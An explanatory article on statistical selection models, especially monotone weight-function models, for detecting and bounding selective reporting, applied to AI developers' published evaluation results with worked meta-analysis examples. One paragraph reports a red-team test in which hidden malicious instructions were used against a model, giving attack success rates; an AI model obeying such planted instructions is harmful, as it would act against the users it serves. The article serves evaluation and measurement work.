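# Estimating selective reporting of AI evaluation results with monotone selection models

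## What is selective reporting, and what does a meta-analysis see of it?

Selective reporting is publishing some results and withholding others based on what they show. Scientists have worried about it for decades, because a literature that consists mostly of successes overstates how well things work. The same worry now applies to AI developers, which test each new model many times before releasing it and largely choose which results to publish. *GardenBench* (2026), which presents a daily test of language models, describes providers publishing the benchmarks on which their models do well and withholding weaker results.

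Meta-analysts, who combine the results of many studies, can use selection models to address selective reporting in science. A selection model is a statistical model with two parts. One describes the spread of results that would appear if researchers published everything, and the other describes how the chance of publication depends on the result.

Suppose a developer compares its new model with its previous one on twenty evaluations and publishes eight of the results, all showing a clear improvement. A reader who trusts the published numbers can conclude that the new model did better on those eight evaluations, but not that it is better overall. If the eight published gains average 5 points and the twelve unpublished results average a loss of 1 point, the mean gain across all twenty is only 1.4 points.

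How much the eight successes show also depends on the denominator, the total number of evaluations run. Suppose the new model is no better than the old one at anything, and each test has a 5% chance of showing a clear improvement by luck. Twenty independent tests would then yield eight or more improvements about three times in a million, so eight out of twenty would be strong evidence of real progress on at least one test. But 160 tests would yield eight on average, and a reader who sees only the eight successes can't tell the two cases apart.

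However, a missing result does not prove selective reporting. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a comparison of developers' reports on chemical and biological risk, suggests that developers may leave out some details for fear of revealing security-relevant information. Other results are missing because the evaluation was never run. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that it may skip laborious tests for models that do not advance the frontier, because the outcome is unlikely to change its risk assessment. The twelve missing results in the example are a case of selective reporting only if they are missing at least partly because of what they showed.

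### Effect estimates, p-values and meta-analysis

An effect estimate is the size of the difference that a study measures. If the new model answers 84% of 1,000 questions correctly and the old model answers 80% of a separate 1,000, the effect estimate is 4 percentage points.

A different draw of questions would have given a somewhat different number. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of evaluation statistics from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the standard error of a simple average score as the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions. The result is about 1.2 points for the new model's score and 1.3 for the old one's. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, or about 1.7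 points.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no true effect. The 4-point gain is about 2.3 standard errors above zero, and luck alone would produce a gain at least that large about 1% of the time, so the one-sided p-value is 0.01. A two-sided p-value also counts equally large losses, which doubles it to 0.02. The choice matters most when a result is bad. If the new model had scored 4 points lower than the old one, the two-sided p-value would still be 0.02, but the one-sided value would be 0.99. Researchers conventionally call a result "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 0.05, a cutoff that Head, Holman and colleagues (2015), in *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, describe as arbitrary.

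Meta-analysis combines several effect estimates into one. Haghnejad and Farahati (2024) explain in *An Overview of Meta-Analytic Methods for Economic Research* that every version computes a weighted average, and the versions differ in the weights. The simplest version weights each study by one divided by its squared standard error, so more precise studies count for more. If one study finds a gain of 4 points with a standard error of 1, and another finds a gain of 1 point with a standard error of 2, their weights are 1 and 0.25, and the combined estimate is 3.4 points.

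This calculation assumes that both studies measure the same true effect. Often they do not, and meta-analysts call real differences between true effects heterogeneity. The random-effects model allows for it by treating each study's estimate as the sum of three quantities:

estimate = μ + u + e

Here μ is the average true effect, u is the amount by which this particular study's true effect departs from that average, and e is chance error. The variance of u, written τ², measures the heterogeneity. The most common method of estimating τ² checks how much further apart the estimates lie than chance error would explain. For the two studies above it gives τ² = 2, which means that true effects typically differ from their average by about 1.4 points. The model then adds τ² to each study's squared standard error before computing the weights, which become 1/3 and 1/6. The combined estimate drops from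 3.4 to 3.0 points, and its standard error rises from 0.9 to 1.4. (Two studies are far too few to estimate τ² reliably, but the arithmetic is the same for fifty.)

Heterogeneity is bound to be large among AI evaluations because a test of coding and a test of legal reasoning measure different abilities. Neither version of the average accounts for studies that the analyst never saw.

### The file drawer

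Scargle (1999), in *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference*, defines publication bias as occurring when a study's results affect its chance of being published, and so of entering a combined analysis. Scargle lists fourteen steps from completing the study to an analyst including its data, and argues that the result can influence the human decisions at each. For example, authors may not write up a dull finding, and editors may reject it if they do. With AI evaluations, one company often makes most of these decisions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result.

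*The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (Rosenthal, 1979) gives the classic description of selective reporting. On what Rosenthal called the extreme view, journals contain the 5% of studies that reached significance by luck, and the other 95% sit in file drawers. Scargle worked through this case with 1,000 studies of an effect that does not exist. Fifty of them reach one-sided significance and get published. Their average z-score (the estimate divided by its standard error) is 2.06, although the true average is zero. An analyst who combines the fifty gets a p-value of around 10⁻⁴⁸, which looks like overwhelming evidence that the effect exists.

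As a safeguard, Rosenthal proposed calculating how many unpublished null studies it would take to reduce the combined result to bare significance, and worrying only if that number is small. In Scargle's example, the formula gives about 78 unpublished studies for every published one, but the true figure is 19, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that the finding was safe. The error comes from assuming that the unpublished studies average zero. Removing the best results leaves the rest with a slightly negative average of −0.11, and 950 of them exactly cancel the fifty in print.

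Milder selection also distorts the published record. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, consider a journal that publishes every significant result and one in ten of the others. If 1,000 studies test effects that do not exist, about 50 will have significant results in one direction or the other, and the journal will publish those and about 95 of the rest. About a third of its published results will then be significant, compared with 5% of all the studies.

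### Withholding a result and altering one

In all of these examples the published numbers are honest, and the bias comes entirely from what is missing. P-hacking is different: researchers change the data or the analysis until a disappointing result becomes significant. Head and colleagues list common ways of doing this, such as checking the results midway to decide whether to collect more data, or dropping outliers after seeing their effect. (They also use "selective reporting" as another name for p-hacking. Here the term covers only the withholding of results.)

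Both practices reduce the number of p-values just above 0.05, but only p-hacking produces a pile-up just below it. Head and colleagues found such a pile-up in p-values extracted from the results sections of open-access papers. About 55% of the values between 0.04 and 0.05 fell in the half nearer to 0.05, compared with the at most 50% expected under honest reporting.

Withholding results and p-hacking can overlap. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (Cai, Pernoud and Xu, 2026) distinguishes "fast" p-hacking, in which a researcher discards a failed experiment and runs it again, from "slow" p-hacking, in which the researcher makes many small adjustments to one analysis. Fast p-hacking is a form of withholding, since the failed attempts go unreported, and in the paper's model it always makes the bias worse. Slow p-hacking makes the bias worse when selection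 is weak but reduces it when selection is strong. The reduction occurs because adjusted results tend to land right at the significance threshold, so they lower the published average when almost all other published results are well above it.

Selection models work much better for withheld results than for inflated ones. Andrews and Kasy assume that they know how results scatter around the true effect before anyone decides what to publish, which leaves little room for researchers to inflate them. Their model still covers researchers who run many independent analyses and submit only the significant ones. Moss and De Bin (2019), in *Modelling publication bias and p-hacking*, consider selection models an almost perfect description of publication bias and find p-hacking much harder to model. A developer who tries ten prompts on one benchmark and publishes only the best score falls between the two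 cases, because nine results are withheld but all ten come from the same questions and so are not independent draws.

### Three states of knowledge

How much an outsider can learn about withheld results depends on what they already know about the latent results, meaning all the results obtained, published or not. Andrews and Kasy distinguish three situations that differ in what the outsider knows.

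With *truncation*, the outsider sees only the published results. For example, a reader might have the developer's eight results but not know whether there were twelve others or none.

With *censoring*, the outsider also knows that the unpublished results exist, but not what they show. This can happen when researchers register a study publicly before running it. The reader can now work out that the developer published 40% of its evaluations and can ask about the rest.

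The last possibility is that the outsider knows the contents too, perhaps from unpublished working papers. Suppose ten of the twenty evaluations showed a significant improvement, and the developer published eight of those and none of the other ten. The outsider can then count what was selected, without needing a model to infer it from the published results alone.

### What AI evaluation results look like

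Three kinds of AI evaluation matter here, and their results come in quite different forms.

*Capability benchmarks* are sets of questions or tasks that measure how good a model is at something, such as mathematics or programming. The score is usually the percentage of correct answers. Chandrahas (2026) gives an example of a fully reported comparison in *evalci*, a software library for comparing such scores: model A beats model B by 3.1 points on 1,319 questions, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.0 points and a p-value of 0.002. A meta-analyst could use these figures directly. But according to Chandrahas, the most common practice is to report one accuracy figure per model and declare the higher one better, without a statistical test.

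*Dangerous-capability evaluations* test whether a model can give substantial help with serious harm, such as building a weapon. Some are experiments on people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work on laboratory tasks with or without AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI access completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The one-sided p-value was 0.759; a small value would have been evidence that the models helped. The researchers had registered the trial in advance, so a record of it would exist even if they had never published the outcome.

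Many other dangerous-capability results do not resemble a scientific study. Anthropic had biology experts rate from 0 to 4 how much Claude Mythos 5.1 helped them, and the median rating was 2. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. The company treats any score above 0.80 as notable. None of these results comes with a p-value, and it is not obvious what "no effect" would mean for them.

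*Red-team exercises* are attempts to make a model misbehave, and their usual result is an attack success rate. One test used hidden malicious instructions against Claude Fable 5.1, a version of the same model with more safeguards. Attackers had a 0.1% chance of succeeding on a single attempt and a 1.0% chance of succeeding at least once in fifteen. But a different attacker, trained on the coding scenarios in the test, succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparisons of such rates often do not support the conclusions people draw from them.

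Where developers report p-values, those values carry some information about the results that are missing. If there is no true effect, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so twenty tests of a model that is no better than its predecessor should produce about one p-value below 0.05 and about ten above 0.5. If eight p-values are published and all fall below 0.05, that could mean that larger ones went unpublished, but a model that really is much better would also produce mostly small p-values. Selection models try to separate these two explanations by estimating a weight function, which is the relative probability that a result with a given p-value is published. The monotone version assumes only that this probability never rises as the p-value rises, which may or may not be enough to infer the unpublished results from the published ones.

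## How does the monotone weight-function model work?

Statisticians developed the monotone model by relaxing the assumptions of a much cruder one. Hedges (1984), in *Estimation of Effect Size under Nonrandom Sampling*, assumed that all studies measure the same true effect and that only significant results are published. Under these assumptions, an analyst can calculate how published estimates would be distributed for any hypothetical true effect, then choose the effect that makes the actual estimates most probable. All the later models also use this method, called maximum likelihood. But journals do publish some nonsignificant results, and Hedges's model gives these a probability of zero.

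Iyengar and Greenhouse (1988), in *Selection Models and the File Drawer Problem*, replaced the all-or-nothing rule with a weight function that the data help to determine. Both shapes they tried give every significant result a weight of 1. In the simpler one, all nonsignificant results share a single lower weight. In the other, a nonsignificant result has a weight of (|t|/t_c)^β, which rises as the result approaches significance. Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and t_c is the value needed for significance. With β = 1.5, a study with |t| at half of t_c has a weight of 0.35. If β is 0 there is no selection, and as β grows the model approaches the 1984 model. Iyengar and Greenhouse suggested fitting several weight functions to see how much the conclusion depends on the choice.

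Two 1992 papers in *Statistical Science* made the weight function more flexible. Hedges (1992), in *Modeling Publication Selection Effects in Meta-Analysis*, gave it several steps and placed it inside a random-effects model, so that true effects could differ between studies. The analyst decides in advance where the steps fall, for example at 0.05. Dear and Begg (1992), in *An Approach for Assessing Publication Bias Prior to Performing a Meta-Analysis*, put the steps at the p-values that occur in the data. This makes the model nonparametric, meaning that the analyst doesn't have to choose a formula for the weight function. However, the estimated weights can jump up and down from one step to the next, and it is hard to tell a real pattern from noise.

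*Selection models with monotone weight functions in meta analysis* (Rufibach, 2018, a preprint of a 2011 article) keeps Dear and Begg's model but adds the constraint that the weight can never increase as the p-value increases. Givens, Smith and Tweedie imposed the same constraint in 1997, but in a Bayesian model, which also requires prior distributions for the unknowns.

### How selection changes the distribution of results

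Let f(y) be the probability density of an estimate y before selection, and suppose that a result y gets published with probability c·w(y), where c is some constant. The density of results that both occur and get published is c·f(y)w(y). Dividing by the overall chance of publication, which is the integral of the same expression over all possible results, gives the density of the published results:

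g(y) = f(y)w(y) / ∫ f(y)w(y) dy

The weight function is identified only up to scale, because a constant c that multiplies every weight cancels out of the distribution of published results. The journal in Andrews and Kasy's example, which publishes every significant result and one in ten of the others, produces the same distribution as a journal that publishes half of the significant results and one in twenty of the others.

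If no study has a true effect, the integral for Andrews and Kasy's journal is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145. Selection therefore multiplies the density of significant results by 1/0.145, or about 6.9, and the density of nonsignificant results by 0.1/0.145, or about 0.69.

### The likelihood

In a meta-analysis, each study i has an estimate yᵢ and a standard error sᵢ. The random-effects model says that before selection yᵢ follows a normal distribution with mean μ, the average true effect, and variance ηᵢ² = sᵢ² + τ², which combines chance error with heterogeneity. (Rufibach writes θ for μ, σ² for τ² and uᵢ for sᵢ.) Applying the formula for g to each study and multiplying the results gives the likelihood of the whole set:

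L = ∏ᵢ f(yᵢ; μ, ηᵢ) w(pᵢ) / Aᵢ

where Aᵢ = ∫ f(y; μ, ηᵢ) w(y) dy

The normalising constant Aᵢ is the relative probability that a study with study i's precision gets published, averaged over its possible results. It varies between studies because precise studies reach significance more often. Suppose the true effect is 0.3 everywhere and nonsignificant results have a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for significant results. A study with a standard error of 0.1 reaches two-sided significance 85% of the time, so its constant is 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.90. A study with a standard error of 0.3 reaches it 17% of the time, so its constant is 0.42.

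The model corrects for selection by dividing by these constants. Suppose the less precise study reports an estimate of 0.6, which is just significant. An ordinary analysis finds this estimate 4.5 times as probable if the true effect is 0.3 as it would be if the true effect were zero. But publication is less likely if the true effect is zero, with a constant of 0.34 instead of 0.42. Dividing by the constants therefore reduces the ratio to 3.6. The result is still evidence for an effect of 0.3 over zero, but it is weaker, and over many studies this pulls the estimate of μ towards zero.

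### Steps, pairs and scale

Dear and Begg's weight function is a step function. It orders the n two-sided p-values from the largest, p₁, to the smallest, pₙ. The first weight, w₁, applies to all p-values above p₂, the second to those from p₂ down to just above p₄, and so on down to zero. Most steps therefore contain two observed p-values, but the first contains only one, as does the last if n is even. There are k = ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 steps.

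Unless p-values are grouped into ranges that share a weight, the weights can't be distinguished from the true effects. If each p-value had its own weight and all studies had about the same standard error, almost any μ and τ² could reproduce the published p-values, given suitable weights. When the weight is constant over a range, the pattern of results within that range must come from the true effects and chance.

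Even after the pairing, the model has many unknowns for the amount of data. With ten studies there are six weights, one of which sets the scale, so the other five plus μ and τ² make seven quantities to estimate from ten results. For the developer in the earlier example, there would be six quantities to estimate from eight published results.

On a staircase, the integral Aᵢ becomes a simple sum:

Aᵢ = w₁Hᵢ₁ + w₂Hᵢ₂ + … + w_kHᵢ_k

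Here Hᵢⱼ is the probability, before selection, that study i produces a p-value on step j. Suppose the step runs from a p-value of a up to a p-value of b, and let z(p) be the number of standard errors from zero that gives a two-sided p-value of p. Then, with Φ for the cumulative normal distribution:

Hᵢⱼ = Φ((sᵢz(a) − μ)/ηᵢ) − Φ((sᵢz(b) − μ)/ηᵢ) + Φ((−sᵢz(b) − μ)/ηᵢ) − Φ((−sᵢz(a) − μ)/ηᵢ)

The first two terms cover positive estimates and the last two cover negative ones. Writing λⱼ for the number of published results on step j, the logarithm of the likelihood is, apart from a constant:

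ℓ = Σⱼ λⱼ log wⱼ − Σᵢ log ηᵢ − ½ Σᵢ ((yᵢ − μ)/ηᵢ)² − Σᵢ log Aᵢ

If μ and τ² are fixed and the weights are otherwise free, the likelihood is highest when wⱼ = λⱼ / Σᵢ(Hᵢⱼ/Aᵢ). The denominator is the expected number of latent results on step j under the model, so the weight is, in relative terms, the number of published results divided by the expected number of latent results.

Suppose twenty equally precise studies are published and ten of them are significant. If the true effect is zero, there should be 19 nonsignificant latent results for every significant one, so the weight of nonsignificant results must be about 0.05. If the true effect is two standard errors from zero, about half of all studies should be significant even without selection, so the same twenty results suggest no selection. The model uses the spread of p-values within each step to distinguish between these explanations.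 If there is no effect, only 20% of the significant results should have p-values below 0.01, compared with 55% if the effect is two standard errors.

Doubling all the weights adds the same amount to the first sum in ℓ as to the last, so the likelihood does not change. The model therefore still needs a convention for the scale of the weights. Dear and Begg fixed the scale by counting the study with the largest p-value twice, which sets λ₁ to 2. Scaling up all the weights then increases the likelihood until the largest weight reaches its upper limit of 1. Rufibach also counted that study twice in both worked examples, but noted that this slightly biases the weights. Double counting also favours a higher weight for large p-values, which makes selection look a little weaker than it is. It seems avoidable in the monotone version, where the smallest p-values always have the largest weight, so an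 analyst could set that weight to 1 and count every study once.

A weight of 1 for studies with tiny p-values means that no other group of studies is more likely to be published, though some studies with tiny p-values may still go unpublished.

The preprint numbers the weights inconsistently, which matters for anyone implementing the model. Its derivation of the likelihood concludes that w₁ equals 1, although w₁ belongs to the largest p-values. A few pages later, its definition of the monotone constraint sets w_k to 1 and makes w₁ the smallest weight. *Estimation of Weight Functions in Meta Analysis* (Rufibach, 2025), the manual for the accompanying R package selectMeta, supports the second version. The package lists p-values in decreasing order, so if weights never rise with the p-value, the last weight must be the largest. The preprint also prints strict inequalities between the weights,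 but neighbouring weights can be equal, and some are in both of its examples.

### Why make the weights monotone?

The main argument for the constraint is its plausibility. If researchers and editors prefer significant results, a smaller p-value should never reduce a study's chance of publication. Rufibach points out that all eight weight functions discussed in Sutton and colleagues' 2000 review of the field were non-increasing.

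The other arguments are statistical. Monotonicity is a compromise between an unconstrained step function, which mostly follows noise because a meta-analysis usually has few studies, and a formula with one or two parameters, which may have the wrong shape. Estimates that respect a true constraint also tend to be more accurate than estimates that ignore it. Unlike methods that smooth the weight function, this one doesn't require the analyst to choose how much to smooth. The result is also easier to read. Rufibach found it difficult to pick out the unselected cases in Dear and Begg's graphs, although Dear and Begg thought that an absence of selection would be visible as a random-looking pattern of weights.

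Most of these benefits depend on the constraint being correct. The agreement among the eight weight functions reflects what statisticians find reasonable, and Rufibach acknowledges little empirical evidence to guide the choice. The agreement also concerns scientific journals, so it is weak evidence about how companies decide what to publish about their own products.

The constraint merges neighboring steps whose weights would otherwise increase with the p-value. If the unconstrained weights were 1, 0.3 and 0.5 as the p-value rises, the monotone fit would typically replace the last two with a shared value between them. The estimated function therefore tends to have a few long flat stretches with drops between them. The drops can occur only at observed p-values, so a drop at 0.03 may reflect a real threshold at 0.05 if no study had a p-value between the two.

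### Fitting the model

Finding the best weights is difficult because the likelihood lacks the simple dome shape that standard algorithms rely on. Rufibach proved that, under mild conditions, it falls towards most of the extremes. Plots suggested that it has a single peak, but nobody has proved this. Adjusting one unknown at a time works well for the unconstrained model. Rufibach could not find a way to extend this method to the monotone model, so he used differential evolution, a general-purpose search method.

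Differential evolution starts with random candidates, each a complete set of values for the weights, μ and τ. It creates a new candidate by adding a multiple of the difference between two existing candidates to a third, then mixing the result with a fourth. If the new candidate has a higher likelihood than the fourth, it replaces the fourth. Over many rounds, the candidates cluster near the values with the highest likelihood. To enforce monotonicity, the program gives any candidate whose weights are in the wrong order a log-likelihood of minus infinity, so the search rejects it. Because the search is random, two runs can give slightly different answers, and the manual's examples fix the random seed.

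The package also computes a confidence interval for μ from the profile likelihood. For each value of μ, it finds the best-fitting weights and τ² and records the resulting likelihood. The 95% interval contains every μ whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the overall maximum. The 1.92 cutoff comes from large-sample theory, which normally assumes a fixed number of other unknowns, but here the number of weights grows with the number of studies. Rufibach argues that monotone functions are restricted enough for the theory to hold anyway, but calls the interval approximate and leaves the proof for later work. Even a proof would offer limited reassurance with ten studies, because the theory describes large samples.

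### Testing whether the weights are constant

A monotone fit will nearly always find some decline in the weights, even in data without selection. If large p-values happen to be a little scarce, the weights fall; if they happen to be too common, the constraint keeps the weights from rising. An analyst therefore needs to know how low the weights would go by chance. Rufibach's test uses the smallest estimated weight as its measure of selection, and works as follows:

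1. Fit the monotone model to the real data and record the smallest weight.
2. Fit an ordinary random-effects model to the same data, to get values of μ and τ² that assume no selection.
3. Use these values to simulate 1,000 new sets of estimates with the same standard errors, and publish all of them.
4. Fit the monotone model to each simulated set and record its smallest weight.
5. Count the simulated sets whose smallest weight is as low as the real one or lower. Add 1 to this count and divide by 1,001 to get the p-value.

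The preprint reverses the inequality in the last step, so its formula counts the simulated sets whose smallest weight is at least as high as the real one. Strong selection would then produce a p-value near 1. For the classroom data below, the printed formula would give a p-value of about 0.90 instead of 0.096. The package's code, in *R/DearBeggMonotonePvalSelection.r* (2025), has the inequality in the right direction.

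The preprint's formula for the density of p-values, used in the third step, seems to contain another mistake, which the manual repeats. It has the heterogeneity σ where the standard error should be, so the density is zero whenever there is no heterogeneity. An analyst can instead simulate estimates from a normal distribution and compute their p-values, as the preprint also mentions. The test is slow because it fits the model a thousand times, and the program displays a warning that it may take up to a few hours.

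### Open classrooms

Rufibach's first example is a standard dataset of ten studies that compared the creativity of students in open and traditional classrooms. A positive effect favours open classrooms. Rufibach could not find out exactly what the studies had measured.

| Study | Effect | Standard error | Two-sided p-value | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.081 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.308 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 2 |
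| 3 | −0.178 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 2 |
| 4 | −0.234 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.598 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.563 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.535 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.779 | 0.24 | 0.0009 | 5 |
| 9 | 1.052 | 0.32 | 0.0009 | 5 |
| 10 | −0.583 | 0.15 | 0.0001 | 6 |

The monotone fit merges the six steps into two levels. A study with a p-value above 0.001 has a relative weight of 28.0%, meaning it is just over a quarter as likely to be published as a study with a smaller p-value. The estimated average effect falls from 0.26 in the ordinary random-effects model to 0.14, and τ² falls from 0.30 to 0.11. The 95% interval for the effect changes from [−0.12, 0.65] to [−0.08, 0.57]. Both intervals include zero, so neither analysis finds a significant effect.

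Rufibach says that the estimated weights clearly indicate publication bias, but the test gives weaker support, with a p-value of 0.096. The smallest relative weight estimated from the ten real studies was 28%. About 95 of the 1,000 sets simulated without selection had a smallest weight at least that low.

The tenth study, the largest with 90 students in each group, raises a more basic problem because it found that open classrooms were considerably worse for creativity. Its two-sided p-value is the smallest in the set, so the model puts it in the most favoured group, along with the two studies that found the largest benefits. That makes sense if journals wanted any clear result, but if they wanted evidence that open classrooms work, this was the result they wanted least, and it was published despite the selection.

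One-sided p-values separate the two cases. The tenth study's p-value is then 0.99995, at the opposite end of the scale from studies 8 and 9. *Adjusting for Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis* (McShane, Böckenholt and Hansen, 2016) explains that a selection model can use one-sided p-values even if the original studies ran two-sided tests, because they serve only to preserve the direction of the result.

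Viechtbauer (2020), in *Selection models for publication bias in meta-analysis*, fitted a weight function of this kind to the same ten studies. Significant positive results had a weight of 1, nonsignificant results 0.028, and the one significant negative result, from the tenth study, 0.091. The estimated effect became slightly negative, at −0.07. The weight of 0.091 is based on a single result and its 95% interval is 0 to 0.45, but even the upper end is far below the weight of 1 that the two-sided model gives the tenth study.

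These weights are much lower than Rufibach's partly because Viechtbauer's analysis assumes a single true effect. Under that assumption, precise studies are very unlikely to give estimates as far apart as 0.78 and −0.58 unless they are the extremes of a much larger set that mostly went unpublished. A model with heterogeneity can instead explain the gap by real differences between the studies. Ten studies provide little evidence for distinguishing heterogeneity from selection.

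Rufibach notes that the monotone model adapts easily to one-sided p-values, but selectMeta computes only two-sided ones. An alternative is metafor, a widely used R package for meta-analysis. In *An issue with selmodel( type="step")*, Viechtbauer (2024) announced an option that forces the weights in metafor's step-function models to decrease as the p-value increases. The analyst has to choose where the steps fall, as in Hedges's 1992 model. Another limitation is that a one-sided monotone function can't give a strongly negative result a higher weight than a null result, though Viechtbauer's estimated weights for the classroom data are slightly higher for strongly negative results.

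A p-value leaves out the size of the study as well as the direction of the effect. A small study with a large effect and a large study with a small effect can have the same p-value, and the model assumes that they are equally likely to be published. Rufibach suggests extending the model so that the weight also rises with the size of the study. The Copas model already makes selection depend separately on the estimate and its standard error, but it can't be fitted to some datasets.

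### Environmental tobacco smoke

The second, larger example is a long-disputed set of 37 studies of lung cancer in people who had never smoked. The studies compared people whose spouses smoked with people whose spouses did not. The original meta-analysis, by Hackshaw and colleagues in 1997, found no reason to suspect publication bias. Copas and Shi reanalysed the data in 2000 and concluded that at least some publication bias was needed to explain the pattern.

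With 37 studies, the staircase has 19 steps. Rufibach could not tell from the unconstrained weights whether there was any selection. The monotone fit merges the steps into four flat stretches, with drops at p-values of 0.03, 0.17 and 0.77. A study with a p-value above 0.17 has 64.8% of the weight of one at or below it. The estimated log relative risk falls from 0.21 to 0.17, which means the extra risk of lung cancer for someone whose spouse smokes falls from about 23% to 19%. The adjusted interval for the log relative risk, from 0.08 to 0.26, still excludes zero.

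Rufibach considers publication bias plausible here and cites a test p-value of 0.13 as some evidence for it. That is generous, since about one in eight sets of unselected studies would give a p-value at least that low. The estimated weight function first drops close to the conventional threshold of 0.05, which fits with selection for significance, but the test did not take the location of the drop into account.

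The adjusted effect can vary widely with the choice of weight function. Viechtbauer fitted seven weight functions to the same data, assuming a single true effect and selection in favour of positive results. The ordinary estimate without selection was 0.186. The adjusted estimates were 0.146, 0.140, 0.100, 0.077, 0.024 and, for two of the models, 0.000. The largest adjusted estimate means that a spouse's smoking raises the risk of lung cancer by 16%, and the smallest means that it does not raise the risk.

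One of the models that eliminated the effect was a step function with five steps. Its weights fell from 1 (for one-sided p-values up to 0.025) to 0.04 (for those above 0.5), although the model did not require them to decrease. Taken literally, these weights imply about 240 unpublished studies in addition to the 37 published ones, which is hard to believe, though the fit itself doesn't rule it out. A selection test rejected constant weights (p = 0.03).

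The direction of effects again explains much of the gap between these results and Rufibach's. When journals avoid nonsignificant results in either direction, adding the missing studies back moves the average only modestly, because they lie on both sides of zero. The average moves much further when journals avoid negative results in particular, because most of the missing studies then lie on one side. An analyst can't distinguish these cases from the p-values unless the model keeps track of each effect's sign.

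### How its authors meant it to be used

The main output of these models is the graph of the weight function, and their developers did not intend the adjusted effect to replace the ordinary one. Dear and Begg describe their method as an exploratory technique to use before a standard meta-analysis, and they considered inference about the average effect and the heterogeneity secondary. Rufibach agrees, and includes the adjusted estimates and their interval only for completeness. If the graph suggests selection, Rufibach advises looking for the cause, for instance by searching for the missing studies, before trying to correct the estimate.

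McShane and colleagues give the adjusted estimates a somewhat larger role. They recommend computing them under many assumptions about the form and severity of selection, and reporting the whole range. For tobacco smoke, that range would run from no effect to nearly the original effect.

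## Can published results show how many results were withheld?

Published results alone can at best give a minimum for the number withheld, and even that minimum depends on assumptions about what the missing results would have looked like. In the classroom example, the monotone model gave studies with p-values above 0.001 a weight of 28%, but this does not mean that 72% of such studies are missing.

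### Why the weights are only relative

Suppose researchers obtain 100 results, 50 of them significant, and publish all the significant ones and half of the others. Readers see 50 significant results and 25 nonsignificant ones.

Now suppose the researchers obtain 200 results, of which 100 are significant. They lose half of each kind at random, perhaps because staff leave before writing up their work. They then withhold half of the remaining nonsignificant results. Readers again see 50 significant and 25 nonsignificant results, but 125 results are missing, compared with 25 in the first case.

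In the first case, significant results are published with probability 1 and nonsignificant results with probability 0.5. In the second, these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.25. The published record depends only on their ratio, which is 2 to 1 in both cases. Collecting more published results would not distinguish the cases, because both would keep producing two significant results for every nonsignificant one.

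*Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (Schimmack, 2026) uses the first case to compare measures of bias. It interprets a weight of 0.5 as meaning that half of the nonsignificant results are missing, which is correct if every significant result gets published. In the second case the weight is also 0.5, but three quarters of the nonsignificant results are missing.

Schimmack points out that the share of all results that are missing also depends on how many were significant before selection. If 90 of 100 results are significant and all 90 appear, a weight of 0.5 means that 5 results are missing. If only 10 are significant, the same weight means that 45 are missing.

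The unknown scale matters only for counting the missing results, not for correcting bias. Andrews and Kasy show that corrected estimates and confidence intervals require only the relative probabilities. In both cases above, 67% of the published results are significant, compared with 50% of all the results obtained, so the distortion is the same.

Other kinds of data reveal the absolute publication rate only if they include information about unpublished results. *External anchors reveal target-population effects hidden by published clinical-trial evidence* (Dan, Nakano and Hoshino, 2026) corrects meta-analyses of drug trials using outside data on untreated patients. These data give the relative chances of publication, but the absolute rate has to come from trial registries.

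If a registry showed that researchers had obtained 200 results, readers of the 75 published ones would know that the second case was the right one. Knowing the fraction published also limits how large the bias can be, even without a model of selection. *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models* (2025) describes Copas and Jackson's 2004 method for calculating this limit. The method assumes that less precise studies are never more likely to appear than more precise ones. If all studies are equally precise, the worst case is that researchers publish only their highest results. For a developer that publishes eight evaluations out of twenty, the published average could then be too high by at most about one standard deviation of the latent results.

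### The smallest number consistent with the weights

Without a registry, an analyst can still calculate a minimum. The monotone model sets the largest weight to 1. Suppose that results in the most favoured range really are always published. The normalising constant Aᵢ is then the actual probability that a study with study i's precision gets published. If Aᵢ is 0.25, researchers obtain four such results for every one they publish, so each published result stands for four obtained, three of them missing. In general, a published result stands for 1/Aᵢ results, and the estimated number missing is:

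M = Σᵢ (1/Aᵢ − 1)

If results in the most favoured range are published only with probability c, each Aᵢ becomes cAᵢ and the number obtained rises to Σᵢ 1/(cAᵢ). Since c can't be more than 1, M is a lower bound on the number withheld. In the example with 75 published results, Aᵢ is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which implies that 100 results were obtained and M is 25. If c is 0.5, the number obtained is 200. Rufibach, following Dear and Begg, expects c to be below 1 in practice because even the most favoured studies face some selection.

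Rufibach's estimates for the classroom data imply about 21 missing studies in addition to the ten published. The most precise published study represents 2.3 studies, counting itself. The three least precise, which are less likely to reach very small p-values, each represent 3.5.

This count is a true minimum only if the model is right and the weights are known exactly. In practice the weights are estimates, and a monotone fit nearly always shows some decline in them, so M will usually be positive even when nobody has withheld anything. Rufibach's test gave a p-value of 0.096 for the classroom data, which is weak evidence that any of the 21 inferred studies exist.

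### How differences in precision reveal selection

To calculate Aᵢ, an analyst needs to know how results would be distributed if researchers published everything. The monotone model assumes that true effects follow a normal distribution. Andrews and Kasy proved that under some conditions an analyst can recover the distribution from the published results, whatever its shape.

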